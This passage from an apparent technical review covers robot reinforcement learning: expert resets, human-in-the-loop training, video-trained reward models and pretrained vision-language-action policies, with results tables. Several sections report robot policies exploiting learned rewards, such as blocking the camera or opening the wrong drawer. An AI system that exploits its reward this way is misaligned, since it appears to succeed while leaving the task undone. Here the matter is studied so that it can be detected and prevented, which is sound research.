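The table gives the number of training rounds, each with 5,000 steps of practice, before a simulated robot reached 70% of the expert's performance:

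| Robot | Maximum-entropy IRL | With expert replay | With the expert's next action too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| "Cheetah" | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Two-legged walker | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| "Ant" | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Batches of only expert data worked worse than mixed batches, probably because nothing then lowered the value estimates for other behaviour. All four tasks are forms of running, where even a slightly better stride increases the reward, so they provide little evidence about tasks that need a long search before the first success.

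On the tree, replay alone would not be enough. Wu and colleagues point out that even if the learned reward is high on the expert's path and low everywhere else, an ordinary algorithm still has to visit the other branches to learn that they are worthless. They propose estimating values *pessimistically*, by assuming that actions absent from the data are bad. The expert never turns right, so the estimate for turning right is as low as possible, and the policy goes left without having to explore. Algorithms of this kind already existed for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from a fixed dataset and can't check whether an untried action is as good as it looks. Wu and colleagues use them inside the IRL loop, where the robot keeps practising and adds its own attempts to the data.

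In a small ant maze, this method reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for expert replay without pessimism. Four offline algorithms were each tested on the same four running robots, and in 14 of the 16 combinations the robot needed fewer rounds than with replay alone. Both exceptions were on the cheetah.

MURAL takes the opposite approach and treats unvisited states as possible successes. Each approach suits the kind of data the robot is given. Success examples don't show a route, so the robot has to explore unfamiliar states to find one. When a full demonstration provides the route, exploring elsewhere is mostly wasted effort, as long as the robot can follow that route.

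### Expert resets inside a learned model

Ren and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why such shortcuts are safe. Standard IRL looks for the best possible policy under each proposed reward, even though the expert may not be the best under that reward. They proved that the robot only needs to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards proposed during training. If no reward scores the expert much higher than the robot, the robot must also do nearly as well as the expert under the true reward. The inner algorithm can therefore ignore behaviour that has nothing in common with the demonstrations, even if it would score well.

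They built two methods on this result. HyPE trains on a mixture of the robot's and the expert's data and needs no resets. HyPER also learns a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and performs the expert resets inside that model, where it can start from any state, even one that nobody could recreate in the laboratory. HyPER takes its starting states from a window that moves from the end of the demonstrations to the beginning, much as MMDP works backwards.

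In the large ant maze, none of the earlier methods that learn by practice earned any reward. HyPE made some progress but scored below cloning, and it beat cloning only with simulator resets to real expert states. HyPER beat cloning without these resets, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed with them.

This depends on the model's accuracy, since in theory the loss from modelling errors also grows with the square of the horizon. Running and walking are relatively easy to model, but grasping is much harder, and none of these experiments included it.

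### When the robot cannot do what the expert did

Most of this theory assumes that the robot could copy the expert exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, because a robot often has a different body from the demonstrator or senses less. Expert resets can then fail in two ways. The robot may learn what to do from the middle of a backflip but be unable to get there, or it may bring a peg close to the hole but be unable to insert it as a person would, because it has no sense of touch.

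To address this, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues start some practice episodes from states outside the expert's demonstrations. Ideally, these would be the states that the best policy available to this robot would visit, but finding them would require already having that policy. They therefore take extra states from other recordings, such as clumsy demonstrations made with the robot itself or data from people playing with it. The reward still comes from the expert's demonstrations alone. They proved that the benefit depends on how well the added states cover those the best available policy would visit, and results on simulated control and locomotion tasks supported this.

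Pessimism has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the wrong approach if the robot has to reach the goal by a different route from the expert's, because it discourages the actions the robot would need.

### A person at the controls

On a physical robot, a person can do much of what an expert reset does in simulation. When the robot gets stuck, the person takes over, steers it back to a promising state and lets it continue. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system around this idea called HIL-SERL. Training proceeds as follows:

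1. A person steers the arm through the task for about five minutes to collect images, typically 200 of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a success classifier.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a separate buffer.
3. The robot practises from camera images. It gets a reward of 1 if the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements on tasks that involve grasping.
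4. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. These corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the robot's own buffer, and each training batch draws equally from the two.

Early on, the person intervenes often and for long stretches. As the policy improves, short corrections are enough, and eventually the robot needs none.

Luo and colleagues compared the system with HG-DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which a person also takes over when the policy does badly, but the policy only copies the corrections. It had the same number of episodes and a similar amount of human help. For the last two tasks in the table, where a person can't usefully intervene in mid-movement, the comparison was with cloning from 50 and 200 demonstrations. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task:

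| Task | Hours of training | Success of the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% |
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% |
| Pick up a USB connector and plug it in | 2.5 | 26% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% |
| Fit the shelf's first side panel | 2 | 77% |
| Fit the shelf's second side panel | 1.75 | 79% |
| Fit the shelf's top panel | 1 | 35% |
| Mount a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 | 41% |
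| Pass an object from one arm to the other | 2.5 | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% |

With 100 trials per task, the true rates are probably above 97%. The robot also took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. The discount factor makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation doesn't reward a policy for being faster than the people it copies.

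The learned reward did little to guide any of this. The classifier gives the same score to every unfinished state, so it only recognises success. Luo and colleagues tested what the human help contributed by removing it on three of the tasks:

| Human help during training | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
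| 20 to 30 demonstrations, with corrections where practical | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robot learned nothing from the reward alone. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, a single quick movement, but the robot did not learn to mount the dashboard part even with ten times the usual number. A demonstration shows the states a competent person passes through, while a correction starts from a mistake the robot has made and shows how to recover from it.

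The human help probably also makes the robot less likely to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Luo and colleagues report that the classifier's accuracy is generally above 95%, but a robot that explored freely could still find images that the classifier mislabels. Their plots for the memory-card task show that the robot's movements became concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections, where the classifier is more likely to have been trained on similar images.

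Some tasks left out part of the search. The memory card, the drive and the shelf panels started in the gripper, though the USB, dashboard and handover tasks did require a grasp. Luo and colleagues assembled a whole shelf by joining three separately trained policies with scripted movements, which worked in all ten attempts. They didn't test the method in unstructured surroundings, and they are unsure whether it would work for much longer tasks.

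### When help misleads the robot

Other laboratories have not always matched these success rates. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL averaged 81% success on five different tasks with a physical arm, with a human intervention rate of 34.3%. Adding a learned agent that handles some of the interventions raised success to 88% and lowered the human intervention rate to 14.6%. In a successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, and the person remains only as a safety backstop.

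Part of the difficulty is that human intervention can hide the robot's mistakes. Suppose the robot tilts a memory card so badly that it would recover only one time in ten, but a person always steps in and finishes the job. Every recorded episode that passes through the tilted state then ends in success, so the value estimate for that state may approach 1 when it should be about 0.1, and the robot has little reason to stop tilting the card. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long interventions that end in success, because they inflate value estimates, especially early in training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces the problem to algorithms that treat every step of a rescued episode alike and so credit the wrong actions.

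People are also inconsistent. *GAINS* (2026) notes that real interventions are often late or noisy, while most methods assume they are reliable. Even so, an intervention shows that somebody thought the robot needed help. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward, so the person's help affects both the search and the reward. It trains only a set of corrections to a fixed policy learned by imitation.

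### Replacing the person with one recording

HIL-SERL still needs somebody to watch the robot for hours. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoSERL, a system that automates the interventions. A window slides along a single recorded path during the episode. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the part of the path inside the window, a motion planner moves it to the nearest point there, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm stops making progress near the target, the planner takes it to a safe point on the path and replays the recording up to the moment of stable contact. Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the system turns them all off, because the recorded path may not be the best one.

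They compared AutoSERL with SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations but no interventions. After equal training times, each policy had 50 test trials:

| Task | Minutes of training | SERL | AutoSERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 20/50 | 50/50 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 6/50 | 50/50 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
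| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 0/50 | 50/50 |

AutoSERL also reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. In these comparisons, the starting positions did not vary.

Replaying the recording gives a physical robot something close to an expert reset. This works because the robot already holds the object and interacts with only one target, so moving the arm to a recorded position recreates nearly the whole recorded state. AutoSERL relied on a person to mark which attempts had succeeded, whereas HIL-SERL used a learned classifier.

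## General reward models trained on robot and human video

Each reward described so far was for a single task. HIL-SERL, for example, needed a new success classifier for every task, and a person had to collect the images for it. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly trained one model on large collections of video and reused it for many tasks. Such a model scores camera images, usually against a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer", so a person can set a new task just by writing a sentence.

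A general reward model might also help with exploration. After training on videos of many drawers, it could score a half-open drawer above a closed one in a kitchen that isn't in its training data, which would guide the robot before its first success. This depends on how well the model scores the robot's clumsy early attempts, which look very different from most of the training videos.

### Similarity scores and reward code

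Value-implicit pretraining, or VIP (2022), turns each image into a list of numbers. The distance between the lists for the current image and a goal image reflects how reachable the goal is, so a shrinking distance can serve as reward (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a 2026 survey). VIP resembles dynamical distance learning but learns from existing video instead of the robot's own practice, and it still needs a picture of the goal.

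Other researchers described the goal in words instead of a picture. Models such as CLIP measure how well an image matches a caption, so the match between the camera image and the instruction can serve as a reward without further training. TOPReward (2026) prompts a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to judge whether a video shows the task completed, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a rough guide to meaning, not a calibrated measure of progress. For example, an image of a gripper touching a closed drawer may match "open the drawer" quite well.

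Eureka uses a language model to write and revise reward code. Like hand-written rewards, this code works best in a simulator because it needs the positions of objects.

### Using time as a label

Many recent models learn progress from the order of frames in successful recordings. If a recording has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so frame 30 of 120 is labelled 0.25. These labels take almost no computation and work for video of people as well as robots.

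Training on successes alone leaves an easy shortcut. Later frames always have higher labels, so a model could fit the data by estimating how much time has passed, without checking whether the drawer has moved. Developers therefore make artificial failures out of successful recordings:

- They rewind part of the video. If a ten-frame recording plays frames 1 to 6 and then 5, 4 and 3, its labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3.
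- They pair the video with the instruction for a different task and label every frame 0.
- They cut the video short, so that it ends with the task partly done.

### Robometer

Real failures are harder to use because nobody knows how to label each frame of an attempt that got halfway and then went wrong. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding comparisons between videos. Even without frame labels, a model can learn that a successful run is better than a failed run of the same task.

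Their dataset contains over one million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, simulated runs and many failures. The model starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters. During training it receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos, and the program minimises the sum of three losses:

1. The progress loss compares the model's estimate for each frame of the first video with t/T. The estimate is a set of probabilities over ten levels of progress, and the program skips this loss for failures without labels.
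2. The preference loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the better video being better. If p is 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and if p is 0.1 it is 2.30.
3. The success loss trains the model to output 1 for the last frame of a successful run and 0 for earlier frames, with extra weight on the rarer label.

Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality. In use, it takes one video and outputs a progress score and a probability of success for each frame.

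Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how consistently its scores rose over time in successful videos, and how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The second measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

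| Reward model | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, progress loss only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With preferences added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With failed attempts added too | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The first column hardly changes between the three versions of Robometer, while τ doubles. Without ties, a τ of 0.31 would mean that 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 would mean 82%. A model can therefore follow successful videos almost perfectly and still be poor at telling success from failure, which a robot in training needs it to do. Part of Robometer's lead over RoboReward comes from its larger dataset, but it still scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data.

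They then used the scores to improve π₀, a large pretrained policy, on a physical arm. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves the policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, since different noise produces different movements. Robometer supplied the reward and detected success, so a person only had to reset the scene. In up to 45 minutes of practice, success on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer, compared with 55% with a smaller version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

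A policy that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average for its first success, so these tasks did not require a long search. Liang and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, where the policies learned two to four times as efficiently with a version of Robometer as with a sparse reward. But they had chosen tasks on which policies trained with the sparse reward eventually succeed almost 100% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that Robometer's reward speeds up learning, but not that it helps a policy find successes it would not reach by chance.

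### RoboReward and the value of accuracy

*RoboReward*, by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), appeared two months before Robometer. Its model gives each whole attempt one score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small relevant change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, 4 means a single minor flaw, and 5 means complete success.

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after comparing learned rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies learned much more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure than from one that predicted progress. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can label them more consistently.

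In the same simulated tasks, reward models that were more accurate on held-out attempts tended to produce more successful policies. Across models taken from different stages of training, accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83. This supports testing a reward model on recordings before using it. However, the policies had already learned from demonstrations, so their attempts probably resembled the recordings more than those of a policy starting from scratch would.

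For the general model, Lee and colleagues collected 45,072 scored examples. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so they had language models write new instructions that an existing video satisfied only partly or not at all. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure at "clean the pot on the stove". This reverses hindsight relabelling by turning successes into failures. The researchers also shortened some videos.

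Among 22 models tested on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked, RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. Errors varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another.

Without the artificial failures in its training data, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The data still included real failures from one robot platform, and the model's error on that platform barely changed. The model had therefore learned little from these real failures about failures on other types of robot.

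Lee and colleagues also trained a physical arm for 6,000 steps per task, using a score at the end of each attempt as the reward:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person marking successes | 75% | 90% |

The person's sparse reward worked better than RoboReward's five-level reward. At these starting rates, signaling success correctly mattered more than giving partial credit.

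### Separate rewards for progress, order and completion

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains three separate models. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one judges which of two frames is closer to the goal, and one judges whether the task is complete. The training videos came from 24 datasets, including two of people handling objects, and the labels for progress and order came from the timing of the videos.

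They used each reward to improve a pretrained policy in simulation, and compared the results with other reward models:

| Reward used for further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Sum of the three new rewards | 55.3% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| New progress reward | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The differences are hard to interpret because each figure comes from a single training run. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so a better reward model had little room to stand out. Still, training with TOPReward or RoboReward left the policy slightly worse than before.

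The progress model's predictions matched its labels only loosely, partly because a single image may not show how much of the recording has passed. The average error was 0.30, while always predicting 0.5 would give an error of about 0.27 if the labels were evenly spread. The scores were still informative. During the starting policy's attempts, their average correlation with the simulator's measure of progress was 0.58.

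On physical robots, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts per task, used the progress scores to pick the promising ones, and trained the policy to copy them. Success improved on all four tasks, from 38% to 57% at putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and from 8% to 88% at pulling a tissue from a box. When the original vision-language model selected the data instead, success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. Selecting attempts this way can make good ones more common, but only if the policy already produces some.

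The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a related approach in π*₀.₆ (2025), a vision-language-action model that learns from its own experience. The company trained a value function that Liang and colleagues describe as estimating the distance to the goal. In general, if each step has a reward of −1, the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps left. A state ten steps from success then has a value of −10, whether the robot has been working for 20 steps or 200. The label t/T would be 0.67 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

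### Waiting, searching and undoing

This dependence on earlier delays makes t/T unreliable whenever a demonstrator pauses. Suppose one person takes 20 seconds to open a drawer and touches the handle after 10. Another waits 20 seconds, then does the same. The touch is labelled 0.5 in the first video and 0.75 in the second. While the second person waits, the label rises from 0 to 0.5 although nothing has changed, so the model learns to reward waiting.

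Zhang and colleagues point out that searching for an object or carefully aligning a part causes similar errors. These activities may be necessary, but they can take a long time without visible progress, while a single successful grasp can complete much of the task in a moment. Mistakes cause worse errors, because if a person drops a bottle and picks it up again, t/T keeps rising even as the bottle falls.

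Training on rewound videos teaches a reward model that progress can fall, but a reversed video doesn't look like a real mistake. A grasp played backwards shows the fingers opening neatly and the hand withdrawing, whereas in a real failure a bottle may slip out and roll away.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore collected real mistakes for *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their dataset has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames that showed a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Progress rises steadily within a stage but falls during a mistake, usually as fast as it had been rising. It then rises faster, so that it reaches the correct value by the end of the stage.

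For example, suppose a stage of 100 frames should take progress from 0 to 0.5. After 40 frames, the progress label is 0.2. If the robot then makes a mistake lasting 20 frames, the label falls to 0.1, whereas a label based only on elapsed time would have risen to 0.3. Over the last 40 frames, the label rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

Different stages can also look the same. When a robot packs two identical bottles, picking up the first looks much like picking up the second. A model may then give high probability to both 20% and 80% progress, and its average of 50% would be wrong in either case. REMORA, a model built by Wang and colleagues, keeps a memory of earlier frames and picks whichever likely value is closest to its previous estimate. It tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model that also used stage labels. However, every recording in the dataset ends in success, so the data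 include mistakes the robot recovered from but none that ruined the attempt.

### States missing from the videos

A robot that explores reaches states not covered by the successful demonstrations and artificial failures that the reward model was trained on. The search tends to find states that the model scores too high, as it does with a frozen success classifier.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Supervised Reward Inference*, even though they trained on correct rewards. Their model predicts the reward for a given state from recordings of someone's behaviour. They trained it on 1,280 simulated tasks with known rewards, using up to 10,000 labelled states per task. The behaviour didn't have to be competent. When the task was to move an object to a target, the model inferred a useful reward from gestures that only pointed towards the target. Policies trained on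 this reward closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues sampled the labelled states separately from the demonstrations, because the labels need to cover the states the policy will visit during training. When the labels did not cover every region a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false local optima that the policy exploited. Performance on moving the object fell sharply with fewer tasks and labels. In a test with misleading demonstrations, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labels per task, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labels per task.

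They suggest keeping the policy close to labelled states, or repeatedly labelling the states it visits. The first restricts exploration. The second resembles the retraining in VICE, but someone has to supply the correct rewards. A simulator can supply them for any state, whereas a video collection covers only the states people recorded.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder test of exploration by training policies from random starting behaviour on 40 tasks, six of them on a physical robot. The policies had no demonstrations, success labels or true rewards, so the reward model had to guide the whole search. Policies trained with Robometer, RoboReward and similar models almost never succeeded outside Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as opening windows and pressing buttons. Even there, Robometer, RoboReward and the earlier ReWiND exceeded 40% success on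 only four tasks. General-purpose models did a little better, with GPT-5 reaching at least 50% on seven tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on five.

The starting policy probably explains much of the contrast with Robometer's own results. There, π₀ already succeeded one time in five, so Robometer mainly had to identify π₀'s better attempts. A random policy produces few good attempts, so the model must rank failures that differ only slightly and that its training data barely cover.

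Schroeder and colleagues distinguish two ways training failed. In *reward hacking*, the model gives high progress scores while the robot achieves nothing. This was the main problem with the general-purpose models, which sometimes scored an object as lifted when it was only hidden from the camera. In the second type of failure, the score stays low but is too flat or noisy to guide the robot, which may then hover near an object or keep tapping a handle.

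Their own model, SOLE-R1, reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. At each step, it writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. The researchers trained it partly on simulated demonstrations that they interrupted with random actions, sometimes followed by a recovery. For these videos, they calculated progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal, so the label didn't depend on time. For real videos, they used t/T (the time step divided by the video's length), with some sections reversed.

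Removing the interrupted demonstrations and keeping only successful runs with reversals substantially increased reward hacking. Robots learned to hover near objects, line themselves up with the target or block the camera's view. Removing the written explanations made the scores flatter, and the robots more often failed for lack of guidance. These results suggest that realistic failures make a reward harder to exploit, and that better detection of small changes makes it more useful for exploration. Even with the full model, 16 tasks remained below 50%, usually because its scores gave too little guidance.

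### When success and exploitation rise together

A policy can exploit a reward model even while it gets better at the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if it opened the upper drawer and left the requested task undone. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and made this mistake 14.1% of the time. Training changed these rates as follows:

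| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Training with Robometer appeared to be going well by success rate alone, but the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer more often, and this carried over to a physical arm. In 120 trials per condition on the arm, they opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's reward.

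A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success from the starting policy's attempts above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of these failures achieve little and are easy to recognise. For wrong-object failures, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training penalises moving away from the starting behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy's probability of each attempt is the original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a strong penalty, any type of outcome that scores above average becomes more common.

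On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If β is 0.5 and every attempt scores the average for its type, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-object failures become more common because they score well above other failures, even though they score slightly below successes.

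Researchers can use this to run a check before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and compare the average scores. On the drawer task, they should expect training to increase wrong-object failures if those failures score above the overall average. In a second task, the arm tended to choose between two cubes by position, so the check compared the scores for stacking the wrong cube and stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-object stacks. Training with Robometer raised these from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, including seven in which they made the prediction before training.

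Several simple remedies failed. Gentler training made the mistake grow more slowly but did not stop it. Removing all reward whenever the robot moved an unnamed object also penalised successes, because the arm often nudged other drawers while opening the right one.

The remedy that worked needs a simulator. After each attempt, the program puts every object not named in the instruction back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score them, so an attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have achieved nothing. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. In the cube arrangement that had caused trouble, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Policies trained this way in simulation also had fewer wrong-object failures on the physical arm.

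Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on videos of the same action performed on a different object in the same scene. Robometer's mismatched instructions come from different tasks, which a model can often tell apart without checking which drawer the instruction means. More specific instructions may not be enough, because RoboReward's training included near misses and RoboReward still gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score.

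The check before training covers only mistakes the starting policy already makes. A policy that begins with random movements may never open any drawer during the check. If it later opens the upper drawer while exploring, the reward model's error will first appear during training.

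## Pretrained robot policies on tasks that start at zero success

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It learns to copy large collections of human demonstrations before it practises by trial and error, so its first attempts aren't random. On tasks like those in the demonstrations, it often succeeds from the start, and its developers can then use a sparse reward because successes are frequent enough to learn from.

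SimpleVLA-RL is a training system that works this way. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) quotes its published results on four tasks in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. The starting policy had learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations per task and succeeded 42.8% of the time on average. Practice raised this to 72.1%, with the largest gain on a hammering task, from 28.1% to 87.5%. Even on the hammering task, the starting policy succeeded often enough that it needed no long search for a first success.

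SimpleVLA-RL improves the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The robot makes a group of attempts from the same starting position. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the policy doesn't change. The other common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each attempt with a learned prediction of the reward, but it can't learn from identical failures either.

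The attempts therefore have to differ, usually through added noise. Many VLA models produce actions by *flow matching*, which turns random numbers into a short sequence of actions in several small steps. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, describes how πRL, a method for training such models, makes these steps more random. One version trains a small network to set the amount of noise, and the other adds a random term to the equation for each step. In both, the policy tries slight variations on its usual actions. This can refine a skill the policy already has, but it rarely produces a long sequence of new actions, and neither version adds a reward for exploring.

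### How common zero-success tasks are

Yardımcı tested how far the skills of GR00T N1.7, a VLA model, extend in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks and a larger pool of 90 called LIBERO-90. The model's developers had released four versions, each with extra training on one of the groups. Each version solved 74 to 95 of 100 episodes in its own group but at most 2 of 100 in any other. The version for long tasks had no success on 65 of the 90 tasks in LIBERO-90. However, Yardımcı ran only ten episodes per task, and a policy with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in twenty.

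Even small changes to a familiar task can leave a pretrained policy with no successes. Kingetsu and colleagues trained π₀.₅, another VLA model, on 50 human demonstrations of each of 29 LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded 97.7% of the time. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects or changes the goal, for example from opening the middle drawer to opening the bottom one. Average success fell to about 30%. On 27 of the 57 altered tasks, the policy failed all 50 trials.

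A policy with a true success rate of 6% would still fail all 50 trials about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so Kingetsu and colleagues describe these as tasks with no observed success. They also report *reward coverage*, the share of tasks on which a policy succeeds at least once in the test. An average success rate of 30% could mean that the policy sometimes succeeds at every task, or that it nearly always succeeds at a third of them and never at the rest. Practice with a sparse reward could improve the policy on every task in the first case, but only on a third of them in the second.

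### Synthetic demonstrations

Kingetsu and colleagues first trained the π₀.₅ policy directly on the altered tasks, using PPO and a success-or-failure reward. Afterwards, it succeeded at least once in 50 trials on 10 of the 27 tasks. Its success rate was 84% or more on seven of these, so a policy can sometimes discover a new skill through noise alone. But the other 17 tasks stayed at zero, and the policy lost all success on three tasks it had sometimes solved before, including one that had started at 20%.

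Too little practice probably doesn't explain why some tasks stayed at zero. Groups of eight to ten tasks got an average of 23.1 million five-action sequences each, or 67 days of practice at 20 actions per second. Even if every attempt lasted 1,200 actions, about ten times as long as a typical demonstration, that would be roughly 10,000 attempts per task. At a 6% success rate, those attempts would produce about 600 successes. The policy's success rate on these tasks was therefore probably far below 6%, which 50 attempts were too few to show.

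SynthDemo-RL adds demonstrations before the practice begins, but a program makes them instead of a person:

1. The simulator supplies the exact position and shape of each object, and a pretrained network proposes ways to grasp it.
2. A scripted controller moves the arm through a series of points, such as approach, grasp, lift and place.
3. If the attempt fails, a language model, GPT-5.5, reads the log and looks at images of the failure. It then revises the points or settings such as the depth of the grasp.
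4. The program repeats this until it has 50 successful recordings of the task.
5. The VLA model copies the recordings, and then practises with PPO for exactly as long as in the direct experiment.

The program solved each of the 57 tasks at least once with the language model's revisions. Without them, it had no success in 25 attempts on 12 harder tasks, which involved drawers, a stove knob, awkward places to put an object, or flat and elongated containers.

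| Stage | Success with objects moved | Success with goal changed | Tasks with a success, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30.0% | 29.7% | 30 |
| Direct practice | 41.9% | 68.4% | 37 |
| After copying synthetic demonstrations | 56.2% | 54.1% | 57 |
| After copying and practice | 97.8% | 97.1% | 57 |

Copying the demonstrations produced a mediocre policy that succeeded at least occasionally on all 27 tasks, and practice then improved it. Among the tasks with moved objects, those that began practice below 50% success ended at 97.0% on average, and the others ended at 98.4%. Two that began at 6% ended at 94% and 100%. The demonstrations didn't have to be good. On the original LIBERO tasks, copying synthetic recordings gave 56.7% success, compared with 97.7% for human recordings, but practice raised the policy trained on synthetic recordings to 96.0%. Ibarz and colleagues' hand-written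 grasping script similarly provided a starting point for practice.

SynthDemo-RL solves the exploration problem with information that a physical robot doesn't have. The program that makes the demonstrations is given the exact position of every object, and the simulator provides a signal for success. Somebody has to build that simulation for each new setting. The program also handles only one kind of motion per task, so it can't open a drawer and then put something inside.

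Kingetsu and colleagues trained a policy in a simulated copy of a real arm's workspace, then tested it on the arm. The policy failed when it used the real cameras. When they instead recorded its actions in the simulator and replayed them on the arm, with the objects placed to match, all 20 trials in each of four conditions succeeded. The movements were therefore physically sound, but the policy had not learned to recognise the real scene.

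### Attempts that grow alike

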